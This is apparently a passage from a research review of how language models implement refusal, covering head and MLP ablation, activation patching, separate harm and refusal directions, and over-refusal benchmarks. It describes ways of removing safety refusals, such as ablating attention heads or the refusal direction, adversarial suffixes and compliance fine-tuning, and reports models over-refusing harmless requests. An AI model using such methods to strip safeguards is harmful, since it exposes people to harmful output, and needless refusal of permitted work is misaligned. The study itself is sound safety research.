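To test whether a component reads the direction, an experimenter changes the component's input and checks whether its output changes. Directional ablation does this to every later component at once, so it can't identify individual readers. In activation patching, the experimenter copies one head's output from a run on a harmless prompt into a run on a harmful one, then checks how the later components respond or how far the probability of a refusal's opening words falls. Path patching changes the input to a single later component while all the others receive the original. These tests pick up indirect effects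 that attribution misses, but they need at least one new run for every component or path.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) applied both kinds of measurement to the same models and got very different rankings. For Qwen3 8B, Frank used pairs of politically sensitive and matched neutral prompts. The attribution step projected each head's output onto the difference between the output vectors for refusal words and for an ordinary answer, instead of onto the refusal direction. On 120 prompt pairs, head 17 in layer 17 ranked only 292nd of the model's 1,152 heads.

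Patching gave this head a larger role. Frank measured how much less probable an ordinary answer was after the sensitive prompt than after the neutral one. Replacing the head's activation in the sensitive run with its activation from the neutral run closed 1.13% of that gap, and the reverse swap produced 0.34% of the gap in the neutral run. This was the strongest combined effect among the ten heads Frank patched. The head attends to the sensitive word in the sensitive prompt and to punctuation in the neutral one. Disabling it reduced the direct contributions of five of six later heads. Those later heads attend mostly to formatting tokens, which suggests that they amplify a signal already in the residual stream instead of reading it from the request.

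Frank calls the early head a gate and the later ones amplifiers, and found the same arrangement in Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, though the heads were in different places. The effects are tiny, however. The gate in Qwen accounts for about 1% of the measured gap, and Qwen refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts. The result is good evidence that attribution can miss a head with causal influence, but weak evidence that this head determines whether Qwen refuses.

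### Why removing one head looks harmless

Frank also tested whether ablating heads changes the replies themselves, using safety prompts and human judges. The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini.

| Heads ablated | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate (layer 13, head 7) | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| The ten top-ranked heads, across layers | 8 |
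| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Ablating the gate alone made no measurable difference, and neither did ablating several heads in one layer. Ablating ten heads in different layers removed most refusals.

A simple example explains the pattern. Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection on the refusal direction is above 1, and ten heads each write 0.4 on a harmful request, for a total of 4. Ablating any one head lowers the total to 3.6, and the model still refuses. An experimenter who ablates the heads one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, although together they produce the whole signal. Ablating eight heads lowers the total to 0.8, and the model answers.

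The heads may also compensate for each other. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* refers to the "Hydra effect", which McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. When researchers disable one component, others change their output and partly make up for it. The ablated head then appears even less important than its share of the original sum.

Frank's table doesn't include a result for ablating ten random heads, so some of the drop to 8 could come from general damage to the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the same kind of intervention across several groups of heads lowered refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, so ablating many heads doesn't always stop refusal.

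Single-head patching gave similar results in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which copied one head's output at the final token from a prompt the model answered into one it refused. For refusals of harmless requests, the most effective heads changed 3 of 49 replies. For refusals of harmful requests, none of the 15 heads tested changed any of the ten replies. The paper suggests that refusal comes from circuits spread over many layers.

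### The Llama-2 exception

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) found, in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, that ablating a single attention head can make a chat model answer many more harmful requests. They tested Llama-2 7B Chat and Vicuna 7B, which is built on the same base model. They scored each head by how much ablating it changed the model's output probabilities on a harmful request, measured by KL divergence. Ablating the top-scoring head, which holds about 0.006% of the model's parameters, raised the average share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna the share rose from 27% to 55%.

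Only a few of Llama-2's 1,024 heads had a noticeable effect when ablated one at a time. The largest effect came from head 26 in layer 2. This is surprising because Arditi and colleagues took Llama-2 7B's refusal direction from layer 14, and according to *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* the direction rarely appears in early layers. If the head matters for refusal, it probably supplies something that later layers use.

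Zhou and colleagues' ablation methods suggest another explanation. They either shrank a head's output to almost nothing or made its attention uniform. With uniform attention, the head at the hundredth token writes an average over all hundred tokens instead of information from the few it would normally attend to. The table shows the average rise in the share of harmful requests answered when they ablated one to five heads, chosen separately for each method by their effect over a whole set of prompts.

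| Method of ablation | Malicious Instruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | +0.68 | +0.63 |
| Output shrunk to near zero | +0.02 | 0.00 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the heads extract safety-relevant information from the prompt. But if refusal depended on that information, silencing the heads should also have reduced refusal, and it hardly did. They attribute the difference to redundancy, since other parameters may preserve a head's influence after it is ablated. Another possible explanation is that a head with uniform attention adds an unusual signal to the residual stream, which disrupts later layers. The ablated model lost little performance on five standard benchmarks, so the disruption would have to be fairly specific to refusal. Either way, the experiment shows that corrupting one head can break refusal, but not that the head normally produces it.

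Zhou and colleagues also replaced only the attention weights of Llama-2's chat model with those of its base model. The resulting model was nearly as safe as the original. Much of the attention mechanism that refusal relies on must therefore have existed before chat training, which fits with the refusals that Kissane and colleagues found in base models.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) uses the refusal direction to pick heads for ablation, and also concludes that safety behaviour depends on a small subset of them. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* puts the number at 50 heads in the Llama models. The first paper also proposes a training method that spreads safety over more heads. If this method works, the concentration results from how companies train their models and could differ between models.

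### Attention heads or MLP layers

Most of these studies examined only attention heads, so they could not have found that refusal depends mainly on MLP layers. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) traced refusal through the connections between components and found that it depended most on the output weights of MLP layers. In Llama-3.1 8B, the most important of these weights clustered in layers 1 to 6 and in the final layer, 31, with few in the middle layers, where the refusal direction comes from. Early MLP layers help the model work out what the words mean, and the last one helps choose the next word, so both affect refusal without necessarily writing to the refusal direction. The paper kept the top 20% of the weights by design, so it can't show whether a much smaller set would have been enough.

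*Beyond Shallow Alignment* found that the components with the largest effect on refusal depend on how the model learned to refuse. It trained the base versions of three models in three ways: on example replies, on example replies with written reasoning, and by preference optimization. It then patched the activations of layers, heads and MLPs on 256 pairs of prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the largest effect after training on plain examples came from a head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from the MLP in layer 31, which promoted refusal. After preference optimization, the effect was spread over several MLP layers. But in Qwen3 8B, MLP layers dominated after all three kinds of training.

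The ranking of components was fairly unstable in some cases. For Gemma 2 9B trained on plain examples, rankings from resampled prompts had a correlation of only 0.45, and every component tested had a similar positive effect. Adding a refusal vector at one head of that model did little to stop it answering harmful requests, as expected from the Hydra effect.

In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, adding a vector at the five layers where harmful and harmless prompts differed most cut the share of harmful requests answered by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points at the five layers where patching had the largest effect. These last five were mostly later in the model, so the vector had fewer remaining layers to influence.

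### Who writes the direction in OLMo-3

Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-3 7B gives the most detailed account so far of which components write the refusal direction. It measured each head's contribution to the direction at layer 16, at the token just before the assistant's turn, and scored how much more the head writes to that direction than to comparable directions. The strongest head accounts for 11.7% of the total score, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. Those 67 are roughly an eighth of the heads in the layers up to layer 16. MLP layers supply 38% of what the model writes to the direction.

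The study also measured what the ten strongest heads read. The table shows five of these heads, and its last column gives the cosine similarity between what each head reads and a separate direction for harmful content.

| Head | Writes to refusal direction | Attends mostly to | Similarity to harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, head 23 | 0.742 | Instruction tokens | 0.26 |
| Layer 14, head 19 | 0.334 | Instruction tokens | 0.25 |
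| Layer 15, head 2 | 0.302 | Other content | 0.23 |
| Layer 13, head 29 | 0.139 | Chat template | 0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 15 | −0.130 | Other content | 0.09 |

The ten heads attend to different parts of the prompt, and what they read is only weakly related to harm, so none of them simply copies a harm signal into the refusal direction. Head 15 in layer 15 is the only one of the ten that writes against refusal, although *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports a small group of such heads in reasoning models.

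Many components also write the direction in Llama-3.1 8B, with MLP layers supplying 30%, but the layer where refusal is determined seems to come earlier. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. At layer 16, patching harmful content into a harmless request still moved Llama towards refusal. Patching harmless content into a harmful request had a clear effect at earlier layers but not at layer 16 (−0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.084 to 0.052). In OLMo-3, the same patch still moved the model away from refusal at layer 16.

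### One layer's direction or every layer's own

Redundancy can also exist between layers. A small independent replication on Llama-3.1 8B Instruct tested this with difference-in-means vectors from 297 harmful requests, all of which the model had refused, and 297 harmless ones. The vector from layer 12 was the most effective. The replication then tested three ways of ablating, each on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The last column of the table gives a log-odds score for refusal, like the one Arditi and colleagues used to choose their vectors.

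| What the experiment ablated | Replies with no refusal keyword | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at every layer | 97 of 100 | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction, at that layer | 97 of 100 | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, except at layer 12 | 98 of 100 | −0.96 |

The flagged replies that the experimenter read were false alarms, but a keyword count doesn't show how many of the other replies were harmful.

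The three methods leave about the same number of refusals in the replies, but their log-odds scores differ. If the score is the log-odds of a refusal's opening words, −3.67 corresponds to a probability of about 2.5% and −0.98 to about 27%. The model always picked its most probable next word, so a 27% chance of refusing rarely produced a refusal. Layer 12's direction therefore removes more of the tendency to refuse than the layers' own directions do, perhaps because the vectors from very early and very late layers partly reflect things other than refusal.

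Skipping the removal at layer 12 made no difference, so the experimenter concluded that layers are redundant. The test is weaker than it seems because whatever the stream contains along the refusal direction at layer 12 is still there at layer 13, where the experiment removed that layer's own, probably very similar, direction. Skipping layer 12 only delays the removal by one layer, so the result would be the same if only layer 12 mattered and later layers carried its output forward.

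Ablating the refusal direction at a single layer is a better test of whether other layers can compensate for its removal. Reblitz-Richardson removed the direction only at layer 16 of OLMo-3, and the number of refusals on 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Removing any of five random directions changed none of the 100 decisions. On a different test, preventing every component from writing to the refusal direction lowered refusal from 25% to zero.

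The direction at layer 16 affects OLMo-3's decision, but removing it there doesn't stop the model from refusing, possibly because later layers write it again. Refusals may also have risen because setting the projection to zero moves a request that was well on the "do not refuse" side towards refusal.

### A narrow channel with many writers

These results could mean that a few components or dimensions carry the refusal decision, or that many parts of the model contribute to it and the refusal direction is only a convenient summary of their combined output.

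The case for a narrow channel is best at the tokens just before the reply. Reblitz-Richardson measured how many dimensions the activations really use there with the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along their $i$-th main axis. If the activations varied equally along three axes and not at all along the rest, the ratio would be 3. At the last template token that each model reads before it commits to a reply, it was 14.7 in OLMo-3 7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5 7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1 8B and 12.8 in the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. At tokens within the prompt, the ratio was above 33 in each of the first three models. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction is also one along which activations vary unusually little, which may be why removing it does so little damage to other abilities.

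Some of this narrowness is expected, because activations at a template token vary only with what attention brings in. The 8 to 15 dimensions are also more than a single direction, and they have to carry everything the model needs to start its reply, including whether to refuse.

The refusal direction is an average difference, so it combines the output of every component that behaves differently on harmful requests, whether that is one head or a hundred. Finding such a direction is not evidence of a single mechanism. Ablating individual components gives better evidence. If a few heads produced nearly all of the direction, ablating them should stop refusal almost as well as ablating the direction itself. Phi-4-mini comes closest to this, with ten heads responsible for about three quarters of its refusals. In OLMo-3, the top ten heads account for less than half of the attention heads' score,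 and the MLP layers write more than a third of the total.

The measurements suggest that the computation is spread across many components, whose outputs add up in a few dimensions at the end of the prompt. This would explain why ablating any one component works much less well than ablating the direction, which removes the whole sum, including any compensation from other components. It would also explain how an adversarial suffix can defeat eight heads at the same time, because they all take their input from the same request.

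The computation may be more distributed in larger models. Frank compared four pairs of smaller and larger models, each pair from the same generation, and in every pair the most influential single head had less effect in the larger model. Most of the head-level studies used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, so the heads they identified may be a poor guide to how larger models refuse.

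## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The harmful and harmless requests in the original experiment differed both in content and in how the models responded to them. The difference between the models' average activations on the two sets could therefore represent harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one for how harmful the request is and the other for how strongly the model is inclined to refuse.

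| Request | Model's reply | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | (1, 1) |
| Harmless | Answers | (0, 0) |
| Harmful | Answers | (1, 0) |
| Harmless | Refuses | (0, 1) |

The usual subtraction uses the top two rows and gives (1, 1), which mixes harm and refusal. Ablating that direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), and adding the vector turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). Refusal would disappear and reappear whether the later layers used the harm number, the refusal number or both, so we can't tell from the original interventions which of these the layers use.

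Comparing refused harmful requests with refused harmless ones isolates harm, since the model refused both groups. Comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered isolates refusal, since both groups are harmful. The first comparison needs harmless requests that the model refused and the second needs harmful requests that it answered, and a well-trained chat model makes few of either mistake.

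The selection rule in the original experiment probably favours a direction that represents refusal over one that represents harm, because it picks the candidate whose removal does most to suppress a refusal's opening words. Models steered with the vector gave harm as their reason for refusing, as when Gemma 7B called yoga dangerous, but this is weaker evidence for a harm direction than it looks. Once a model has written that it is unable to help, it has to give a reason, and harm is probably the most common reason in the refusals it learned from.

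### The same request read at two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the chat versions of Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B refused fewer harmful requests when the prompt lacked the post-instruction tokens, the part of the chat template that follows the user's request. Refusal fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models had processed the whole request in both conditions, so part of the computation behind refusal must happen at the template tokens.

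They therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last post-instruction token, where researchers usually calculate the refusal direction. They sorted prompts into the four groups in the table above. The model refused most harmful requests in the standard collections, so to find enough that it answered, they added requests from Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request. For harmless requests that the model refuses, they used XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words. Llama-3, for example, declined to explain how to "sever" one's employment with a company.

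At each layer and token, they averaged the activations of the two well-handled groups, harmful requests that the model refused ($\mu_{\text{hr}}$) and harmless requests that it answered ($\mu_{\text{ha}}$). They then scored each mishandled prompt, with activation $h$, by which average it resembled more:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{hr}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{ha}})$$

A positive score means that the prompt's activations resemble those of harmful requests that the model refused. If activations at a token mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, harmful requests that the model answered should score above zero and harmless requests that it refused should score below zero. If they mainly reflect whether the model refuses, the signs should be reversed.

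In all three models, the average scores at the last token of the request tracked harm, while those at the last post-instruction token tracked refusal. This difference appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also checked the tokens between these two positions and those just before the end of the request. The last token of the request was the only one where the scores sorted both mishandled groups, harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused, by harm in every model.

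These are averages, and individual prompts follow the pattern much less consistently. Zhao and colleagues also turned the score at the last request token into a classifier, which labels a prompt harmful if its average score across layers is above zero. It correctly labelled 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 answered, but only 59.3% for Llama-3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. It did better on harmless requests that the models refused, correctly labelling 100%, 78.5% and 91.6%, in that order. Some of the Sorry-Bench requests may be mild enough that the models barely represent them as harmful. Even so, the evidence that a model recognises the harm in requests it answers is much stronger for Llama-2 than for the other two.

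### A question that separates harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues next calculated a difference-in-means vector at each of the two tokens. They call the vector from the last request token the harmfulness direction and the one from the last post-instruction token the refusal direction. Both vectors come largely from the same prompts, harmful ones that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, so harmfulness and refusal are still confounded in each. The two labels therefore need further evidence, which the researchers looked for by steering the models.

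Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the models' activations made them refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, with 94% refusals, and the refusal direction at layer 11, with 100%. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions was low, at about 0.1 in Llama-2. For comparison, the activations of requests that the model refused had an average similarity of 0.57 to the refusal direction.

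Two vectors could both cause refusal for different reasons, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test to separate recognising harm from refusing. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, a vector that makes the model treat the request as harmful should change its answer to "Certainly", while one that only pushes it to decline should leave the answer at "No".

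| Vector added to a harmless request | Reply to the request itself | Reply to the question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers it | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | Often refuses | Moves towards "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | Refuses | Mostly stays at "No" |

On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction shifted the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. The main results are for Qwen2, and Llama-3 gave consistent results when the question was reworded.

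The evidence for the harmfulness direction is good, because the same vector leads to "I can't help" in one setting and "Certainly" in the other, which a vector for negative wording could not do. The evidence for the refusal direction is weaker. If that direction raised the model's estimate of harm and also made "No" more likely, the two effects would oppose each other, and the answer would show only which was larger. Subtracting it tended to produce affirmative words, so it does have some effect on wording.

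Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token. Its weak effect on the request's own tokens fits the idea that refusal forms later, but the comparison changes both the direction and the tokens it is added to.

Harm directions also vary by subject. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm, against 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The researchers subtracted different harmfulness directions on requests about hate, harassment and violence, and counted how often the model answered that the request was harmless. The direction from the same category produced this answer 100% of the time, the one from political campaigning 32%, and the average over all categories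 52%. The direction from adult content also produced it 100% of the time, so some categories share a direction. These results are consistent with Qwen2 representing several kinds of harm and converting them into a common refusal signal.

Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and warn that it may not hold in models larger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones they tested. Later work has found a similar split elsewhere. *HARC* (2026) calculated both directions in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and found that their similarity varies by layer. In Llama-3.1, they diverge most in the late layers. *Knowing without Acting* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between a "recognition axis" and an "execution axis".

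Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Differentiated Directional Intervention*, also agree with Zhao and colleagues that detecting harm and carrying out a refusal are separate functions. They argue that a single direction combines the two, and they assign a direction to each. As a different kind of evidence, they show that treating the two separately bypasses safety training more effectively than earlier methods. This suggests that a single direction misses something the model uses to refuse, but it doesn't establish that one of their directions represents harm. The question-and-answer test addresses that more directly.

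### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, something has to connect the two. In Llama-3, raising the harm signal produced refusals almost every time, so the connection there is strong, but it seems to be weaker or less direct in other models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, the study of Sarvam-30B, added a harm vector at layer 10 and found that its effect on the probability of refusal words disappeared before the output. The change in activations that accompanies refusal is nearly at right angles to the harm axis, and its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

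This also bears on why models refuse less in some languages. The earlier explanation was that harmful requests in those languages don't lie far enough along the refusal direction, possibly because the model fails to recognise the harm. In Sarvam-30B, the middle layers detect harm in every language tested, but the model still refuses unevenly across languages, so at least some of the gap must arise after detection.

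*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) links the two stages to different components. Across 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, attention outputs in the base models already distinguished harmful requests, especially in early layers. In the chat models, MLP layers wrote most of the signal that selectively favours refusal. Intervening on the earlier attention outputs shifted the refusal signal, and restoring the original MLP outputs considerably weakened that shift. On this account, chat training mostly teaches MLP layers to turn a harm signal already present in the base model into a refusal.

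Refusal may use only a small part of what the model represents about right and wrong. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between prompts along a growing set of directions for moral content. As the set grew, the effect on the model's moral judgements kept increasing, but the effect on refusal levelled off at one direction, the one for harm. A model could therefore judge a request wrong in several respects while only one of them influences whether it refuses.

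A similar gap exists outside safety. According to *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026), models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters often answer unanswerable mathematics and coding questions, even though they have a direction that represents whether such a question is unanswerable. That direction is nearly perpendicular to their safety-refusal directions.

### Attacks that leave the harm signal in place

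The separation helps to resolve an apparent conflict over adversarial suffixes. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues paired 64 harmful requests with 64 ordinary ones, subtracted Vicuna 13B's activations within each pair, and took the main axis along which the differences varied. This vector distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with over 90% accuracy, even when they added a suffix that got past the model's refusals in the vast majority of cases. They concluded that the model still registered the harm and that something else explained its compliance.

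Arditi and colleagues found, however, that a suffix lowered harmful requests' similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless ones. The choice of token probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results. Harm could survive at the end of the request while refusal disappears at the end of the template, but Zou and colleagues' prompts also ended with the label for the assistant's turn, and their method normally reads the last token.

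The two-number model explains this better. A suffix that suppresses only the refusal number moves a harmful request from (1, 1) to (1, 0). A classifier that uses the harm number still labels the request correctly, even though the refusal number has fallen to the harmless level. The projection on a direction that weights both numbers equally, (1, 1), would fall only by half, from 1.41 to 0.71. Arditi and colleagues measured a nearly complete drop, so their direction in Qwen 1.8B was probably closer to pure refusal, at least for that suffix.

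A classifier can still separate harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy after the harm signal has weakened, as long as harmful requests still score higher. The two studies also used different models and suffixes, which may explain some of their disagreement.

Zhao and colleagues' results support the claim for suffix attacks but not for every kind of attack. The table shows how often their classifier, applied to the last token of the request, still labelled a prompt harmful after an attack succeeded.

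| Type of attack | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Attack template around the request | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Request reworded to persuade | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Persuasive rewording often lowered the harm signal itself, perhaps because it changes the content of the request, whereas a suffix leaves the original words in place. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared activations at the final template token with and without a suffix, and found that the suffix shifted them strongly towards features such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure". These features describe harmful output, not a judgement about the request, but the shifts make it unlikely that a suffix works by making the request look harmless.

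Training can also remove refusal without removing the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harm score at the last request token hardly changed.

The classifier is a limited measure of harm in general. On ToxicChat, a collection of user messages, it caught 34.0% of unsafe messages with Qwen2 and 31.7% with Llama-3, while Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2%. Adding about 50 examples of the relevant kind greatly improved its results on another collection, which fits the finding that harm directions differ by category.

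### The same content with and without refusal

Two papers from November 2026 add cases in which refusal changes while the harmful content stays the same. In the first, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Llama-3.1 8B refused many hazardous questions when they were open-ended but almost none of the same questions in multiple-choice form. The paper calculated its refusal direction from prompts the model refused and prompts it answered, so this vector targeted refusal more directly than the original one did.

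Questions that the model usually refused when open-ended had a cosine similarity with the direction of 0.11 to 0.12 in that form and about 0.04 in multiple-choice form. Harmless questions scored about 0.03 and a reference set of harmful requests about 0.34. The multiple-choice format therefore lowered the similarity almost to the harmless level, although even the open-ended versions were only about a quarter of the way from harmless to harmful. In Qwen3 8B, the differences were small and noisy.

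The paper presents this as an extension of Zhao and colleagues' separation. It shows that harmful content alone doesn't determine a prompt's position on the refusal direction. But the paper measured whether the model had the knowledge to answer the questions, not whether it still represented them as harmful, so half of the proposed separation remains untested.

Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, examined 13 cases in which Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused a message in one form but not in another with the same overall meaning. They measured the difference between the two forms' activations at layer 52, over the last 21 tokens of the prompt, and added it to the activations of the form the model had not refused. The model then refused in 12 of the 13 cases.

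The researchers chose these cases from 108 because they showed the mismatch, so the 12 is not an estimate of how often this happens. Adding back the whole difference also amounts to replacing the activations with those from the version the model refused. The result therefore shows that the cause of the different replies is in those activations, but not that it is a single direction.

### What "mediates" can mean

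In causal analysis, a variable mediates an effect if the cause works through it. For Arditi and colleagues' claim, the cause is a harmful request, the effect is a refusal, and the proposed mediator is the activation's component along the refusal direction.

The ablation result still holds when harm is separated from refusal, but its interpretation is narrower. The refusal direction appears to carry a signal that comes after the model has recognised harm and before it writes the reply. Saying that the direction "mediates" refusal is accurate for that step, but would be misleading if it implied that the model recognises harm along the same direction, or that ablation makes the model represent a harmful request as safe. Likewise, a low projection on the refusal direction doesn't show that a model has failed to recognise the harm in a request.

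The share of refusal that passes through this step varies by model. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) inserted wording that raised refusal in eight models, then reversed the average shift in activations that the wording caused at two tokens just before the reply. This removed 41% of the extra refusals in a Llama model and 92% in Qwen3.5 0.8B and a Phi model, with the other models in between. Random shifts of the same size, at right angles to the original, changed the refusal rate by at most 0.02. The 41% probably understates the direction's role in the Llama model, because the intervention changed activations at only two tokens. Some refusals may still bypass the direction, as those caused by Llama-2's system prompt seem to.

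The vectors that *COSMIC* calculated under a refuse-everything prompt, which reflect harm more than refusal, removed refusal in Llama-3.1 but mostly not in Qwen2.5 72B. This is another reason for caution about a clean division between harm and refusal. The two may overlap at the template tokens in some models and not in others. If so, a vector built from the standard prompts would contain a different mixture of them in each model.

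## A separate direction for refusing harmless requests

A chat model over-refuses when it turns down a harmless request, usually because the request resembles a harmful one. Llama-2 7B, for example, would not explain how to kill the lights in a room because it treated this as a request about violence. The original experiment drew its harmless prompts from everyday instructions that the models almost always answered, so it can't show whether over-refusal works in the same way as refusal of harmful requests. If the two depend on different directions, ablating one direction might remove one type of refusal and leave the other intact.

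### Measuring over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions written by hand, 25 of each of ten types. Some contain a word with a second, harmful meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others use a violent figure of speech, apply a violent verb to weeds or fish, or ask about violence in a video game. A model that answers everything would score perfectly on these questions, so the team also wrote 200 unsafe ones by changing as few words as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person".

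The researchers labelled each reply by hand as a full answer, a full refusal or a partial refusal, such as one that objects to "killing" time at an airport and then suggests ways to pass it. With its default system prompt, Llama-2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Without the prompt, the figures were 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. An early Mistral 7B model refused almost none of the harmless questions, but it also answered more of the unsafe questions than any other model tested.

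Röttger and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", meaning models react too strongly to particular words. *Which Words a Model Fears* tested this on harmless prompts that eight newer models refused. Replacing one word with a synonym without harmful associations lowered refusal by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2. Wording matters, but a single word rarely explains most of the refusals. Llama-2 70B also often recognised a harmless setting and refused anyway. When asked about killing someone in the game Call of Duty, it declined to give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life".

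Later collections are larger and often harder. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts written by language models, including about 1,000 difficult ones called OR-Bench-Hard. PHTest has 3,260 prompts and OKTest has 350. The choice of collection can change the conclusion. *FalseReject* (2025) found that Llama-3.1 8B refused 3.5% of OR-Bench prompts, 8.8% of XSTest's harmless questions and 48.1% of the prompts in its own, harder test. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025), Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout refused about 0.3% of English OR-Bench prompts. Newer models don't always refuse less. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models told to adopt a persona and found that false refusals fell in later Llama and Qwen models but rose from Gemma to Gemma 2.

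Automatic classifiers have largely replaced hand labelling. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) measures over-refusal as the share of XSTest's 250 harmless questions for which the WildGuard classifier detects a refusal. It counts a reply as an answer when the classifier's output is unreadable, which could make over-refusal look slightly rarer than it is.

You can't tell much about a model's judgement from its refusal rate alone. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology research prompts, also reports Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. Here it is the refusal rate on requests that deserve refusal minus the rate on requests that don't. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model tested, but its J was close to zero, so it barely distinguished between the two kinds of request. Claims of reduced over-refusal therefore need to include the refusal rates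 for both kinds.

### Making one vector perpendicular to another

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to stop models refusing harmless requests without affecting their refusal of harmful ones. They took 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts from the sources used in the original experiment, and 128 "pseudo-harmful" prompts, which are harmless but sound dangerous, from OR-Bench-Hard. They kept a harmful or pseudo-harmful prompt only if the model's first token was more likely than not to begin a refusal.

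At each layer and post-instruction token, they then calculated two differences in means:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{pseudo-harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They called $v$ the true refusal vector and $w$ the false refusal vector. They chose among the candidates using 32 held-out prompts of each kind and a version of the original selection rule.

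Ablating $w$ as it stood did not work. The table shows the share of prompts that Llama-2 7B answered after each ablation.

| Vector ablated | Harmful prompts | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| True refusal vector | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| False refusal vector | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| False refusal vector, made perpendicular to the true one | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

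The false refusal vector removed over-refusal, but the model also began to answer nearly half of the harmful prompts. This is unsurprising because $v$ and $w$ both come from comparing prompts the model tends to refuse with prompts it answers, so any signal common to all refusals would end up in both vectors.

The remedy is to subtract from $w$ its component along $v$, a step called orthogonalisation. With $\hat{v}$ as the unit vector along $v$,

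$$w' = w - \lambda\,\hat{v}\,(\hat{v} \cdot w)$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for full orthogonalisation. This is the same arithmetic as directional ablation, applied to a vector instead of an activation. The researchers then selected the best $w'$ and ablated it from the model.

Suppose that $\hat{v}$ is (1, 0) and $w$ is (3, 4). The component of $w$ along $\hat{v}$ is (3, 0), so $w'$ = (0, 4). Now take an activation (5, 2). Ablating $w'$ gives (5, 0), with the first number unchanged. Ablating the original $w$ would give (2.24, −1.68), which removes more than half of the first number. In general, when $w'$ is perpendicular to $\hat{v}$, ablating it cannot change an activation's projection on $\hat{v}$:

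$$\hat{v} \cdot \big(x - \hat{w}'(\hat{w}' \cdot x)\big) = \hat{v} \cdot x - (\hat{v} \cdot \hat{w}')(\hat{w}' \cdot x) = \hat{v} \cdot x$$

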